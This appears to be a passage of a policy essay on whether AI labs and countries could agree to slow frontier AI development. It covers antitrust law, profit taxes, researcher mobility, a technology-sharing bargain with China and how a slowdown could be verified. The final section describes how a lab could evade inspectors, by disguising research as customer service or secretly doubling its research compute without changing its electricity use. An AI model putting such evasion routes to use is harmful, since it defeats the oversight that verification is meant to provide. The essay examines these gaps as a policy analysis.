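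Amodei thinks one company's good practices can spread without a law. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This seems plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report. A lab that slowed down might also attract some researchers, but it would lose others who wanted to work on the best models.

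### What American antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that decides on its own to slow down doesn't break it. Rivals that notice and slow down too are usually within the law as well, as long as they haven't agreed to do so. But an agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. The customers' lawyers argue that Amodei made an offer in public and that Altman accepted it.

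Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reasons. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to slow research could fall into either group. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled by promising not to restrict one another's research.

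A sincere concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that judges can't accept the argument that competition itself is harmful, and that anyone who wants an exception should ask Congress.

| What the labs do | How antitrust law would probably treat it |
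|---|---|
| One lab slows down by itself | Lawful |
| Others follow without any agreement | Usually lawful |
| Labs agree on safety tests | Courts weigh benefits and harms |
| Labs agree to limit their research | Serious risk of being illegal |
| Labs jointly ask Congress for a limit | Lawful |
| Labs obey a limit set by Congress | Lawful |

Gan points to existing Justice Department guidance under which qualifying joint research and standard-setting get more lenient antitrust treatment. That should help labs develop a common test for dangerous behaviour, but it offers less protection if they agree to limit their research.

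The labs therefore need a waiver only if they want to set the limit themselves. If Congress or a regulator acting under a new law set it, they could follow it without agreeing with each other on anything. The lack of a waiver also doesn't explain why a lab hasn't slowed down alone, so Sacks has a point. But he ignores that a lab would refuse to because it would bear most of the cost and its rivals would get most of the benefit.

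### Safety or a cartel?

Many critics think the labs are using safety to protect themselves from competitors. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the labs asked for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

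Suspicion of the labs' motives is reasonable because a slowdown could be very profitable for them. Each lab spends billions of dollars on research partly to keep up with the others. If they all cut that spending together, they could keep the savings and charge more for their models, because no rival would be about to release a better one. A lab could therefore support the same rule out of greed or out of fear, and its support wouldn't show which.

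We could learn more about the labs' motives from the details of the rule. A lab worried mainly about safety should accept limits set by an independent regulator, without discussing prices with other labs or getting special protection from newcomers that follow the same rules. It should also be willing to keep buying computing power. If the labs cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 7.7%, as in Gan's one-year slowdown, and gave the rest to customers, the customers' share would almost double. A cartel would rather buy fewer chips than supply customers with that much more computing power.

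Sacks would rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. This could work well for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's records. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and the labs in Gan's model race even though they would already lose everything in a catastrophe.

### Would researchers and companies move abroad?

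A country could make its own labs follow a rule, but the people and companies involved might leave. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, 2016) used patent records from 1977 onward to follow "superstar" inventors, the top 1% by patent quality, and compared how inventors of different quality moved in response to changes in countries' top tax rates.

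Very few star inventors left their home countries because of tax. When the share of income that inventors kept after tax in a country rose by 1%, the number of domestic star inventors working there rose by only 0.03%, while the number of foreign ones rose by about 1%.

Suppose a country raises its top tax rate from 40% to 50%, so inventors keep a sixth less of each extra dollar. With these elasticities, it would lose about 0.5% of its domestic star inventors and 17% of its foreign ones. If half of its stars were foreign, it would lose about 9% of them overall. This would matter to American AI labs, which employ many researchers from abroad.

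But the study covers much smaller fortunes and ordinary changes in tax rates, and a special tax on AI wealth could provoke a stronger reaction. On the other hand, star inventors were less sensitive to a country's taxes if their employer did more of its research there, and the leading American labs do most of their research in the United States. An AI researcher who leaves also needs another employer with enough chips. American citizens wouldn't escape federal income tax just by moving, because the United States taxes them wherever they live.

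Companies can move their profits more easily than their staff, by assigning patents or other valuable rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Governments have competed for these profits by cutting corporate tax rates. The worldwide average fell from about 40% in 1980 to less than 25% by 2020.

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed to limit this competition with a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies. When a company earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, its home government can collect roughly another $1 billion to bring the total to 15%. If the home government doesn't, other countries where the company operates can collect it instead. The low-tax country therefore gains little by staying out, which is a good answer to Vinge's objection.

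The global minimum tax on corporate profits depends on the cooperation of the largest countries. The United States objected to other governments using it to tax American companies, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main parts. Most of the leading AI labs are American, so a similar tax on AI profits would achieve little without American support.

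A minimum tax for AI would also need a different design, because a flat tax doesn't weaken the incentive to race. Governments would have to agree on a much higher rate for profits above a threshold. They could base the tax on where customers live, which a lab can't change by moving its headquarters. To avoid the tax, a lab would have to stop selling in those countries, and few labs could afford to lose both the American and European markets.

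### How much time China's distance allows

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, which limits how long American labs could slow down alone before a rival caught up.

In Gan's model, a common rule that delayed the American labs by six months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 61%, and a 12-month delay would lower it to 47%. If Chinese labs were six months behind and kept their present speed, the American labs could accept the six-month delay without falling behind, but they would use up their lead and might then take less care. The calculation leaves out any danger from the Chinese labs' own AI models.

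Chinese labs might also slow down if the leading labs did. Followers learn from the leaders' models and from seeing which approaches work, so they would have less to copy. Chinese labs also depend on advanced chips, which the United States restricts. Amodei would keep those restrictions while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

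American labs could slow down somewhat without immediately losing their lead, so the strongest version of Vinge's objection is wrong for a short slowdown. But they couldn't take the 69 months that Gan's best common rule would require unless China slowed down too.

An agreement with the Chinese government could stop Chinese labs from releasing more open-weight models, but it couldn't recall the ones they have already released.

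### Sharing technology with a rival that stops racing

A leading country could keep doing research and share its older discoveries with a rival that agrees to do no research of its own. Stafford and Trager (2022) study this bargain in *The IAEA Solution*. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons.

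In one model, two countries accumulate knowledge about ordinary AI. Any new discovery might be the last one needed for "transformative AI", which gives a lasting benefit to the first country to reach it and does lasting harm to the other. Research by either country can also cause accidents that hurt both. The countries can strike a bargain in which the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both start racing again.

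The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gives up the chance to be first, but gets useful technology without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is doing risky research and the laggard gets methods the leader has already tested.

Whether the bargain works can depend on how far ahead the leader is. In one example with very high stakes, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead.

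| Leader's advantage | Result |
|---|---|
| One discovery | The laggard prefers to race because it might win |
| Two discoveries | Both accept the bargain |
| Three or more | The leader prefers to stop sharing because it will probably win anyway |

A competitor that is far enough behind may drop out without any agreement if ordinary AI discoveries aren't too valuable. Otherwise, both sides will want to keep doing research for its immediate benefits, however large the gap between them. This may well be the case for AI, since labs already earn billions of dollars from models that fall far short of transforming the world.

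Lower stakes can also break the bargain. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in their example, the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything, however far ahead it is. Shrinking the reward for AI breakthroughs gives labs less reason to hurry, but it may also make a leading country less willing to make a deal.

Paying the laggard to stop sometimes works too, but a laggard that gets only money falls further behind each year, until the leader can safely stop paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

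Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The American and Soviet governments originally wanted only to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final treaty also promised access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned of a rapid increase in the number of nuclear powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

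Historians disagree about how much the promise of technology mattered, since many countries also relied on allies for protection. Some evidence suggests that civilian help made countries more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a programme.

For AI, the hardest part would be persuading China to let the United States reach the most powerful systems first, or the reverse. Countries that joined the nuclear treaty gave up a weapon that others already had, whereas China would have to drop out of a race it might still win and then trust the winner. The bargain would leave all the rewards with the leader. It could stop the race between countries, but American labs would still have to stop racing one another.

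### What inspectors could see

No country will hold back for long if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Stafford and Trager find that a bargain can sometimes last without full inspection. The country that is behind may not cheat if transformative AI is far away or if an accident would reveal its secret research. The leader could also share discoveries on a fixed schedule, so that nobody would need to know exactly when it made them. But a run of bad luck could then leave the leader with nothing to share, and its rival might think the leader was cheating.

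How much inspectors would need to know depends on what the rule limits.

| What the rule limits | What inspectors could see | What a lab could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Profits | Audited accounts and tax returns | Profits moved to another country or another part of the company |
| Computing power | Chip sales, large buildings and electricity use | What the chips are doing |
| Secrecy, through a duty to publish | Finished models and published papers | Findings that researchers keep to themselves |

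Profits are the easiest thing to check within one country, because tax authorities already have the power to inspect accounts. They are much harder to compare between countries. A government could support its lab through cheap loans or military contracts, so the lab could race without showing a profit. Accounts also appear months after the research they cover.

Computing power is the easiest part of AI development to observe across borders. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity is hard to hide, and only a few companies make the chips that go into it. But the total amount of computing power doesn't show how fast a lab is improving its models. A rule on the share of computing power used for research would need inspectors to distinguish research from serving customers. This is becoming harder as AI agents do more of the research, because an agent designing the next model uses chips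 in much the same way as an agent working for a customer.

A lab could gain a lot from a small deception. Suppose three labs each agree to put 7.7% of their computing power into research, and one secretly doubles its share. Its total electricity use wouldn't change, but by Gan's formulas it would finish about five months before the others, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33% to 42%.

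Unpublished findings are the hardest to observe. Evaluators who worked inside a lab every day might notice them, along with research that the lab had disguised as customer service. American labs have begun to accept such evaluators from American organisations. A rule that included China would require each country to let in evaluators the other trusted, and each would suspect those evaluators of being spies.
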